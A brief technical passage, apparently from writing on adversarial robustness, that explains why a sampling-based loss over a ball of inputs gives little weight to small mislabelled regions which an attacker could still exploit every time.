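A program can estimate p by sampling, so this loss doesn't require a search through the whole ball, but it gives little weight to small mislabelled regions. If a mislabelled region makes up 0.01% of the ball, the loss with β = 0.01 is only 0.01, even though an attacker who finds the region succeeds every time.
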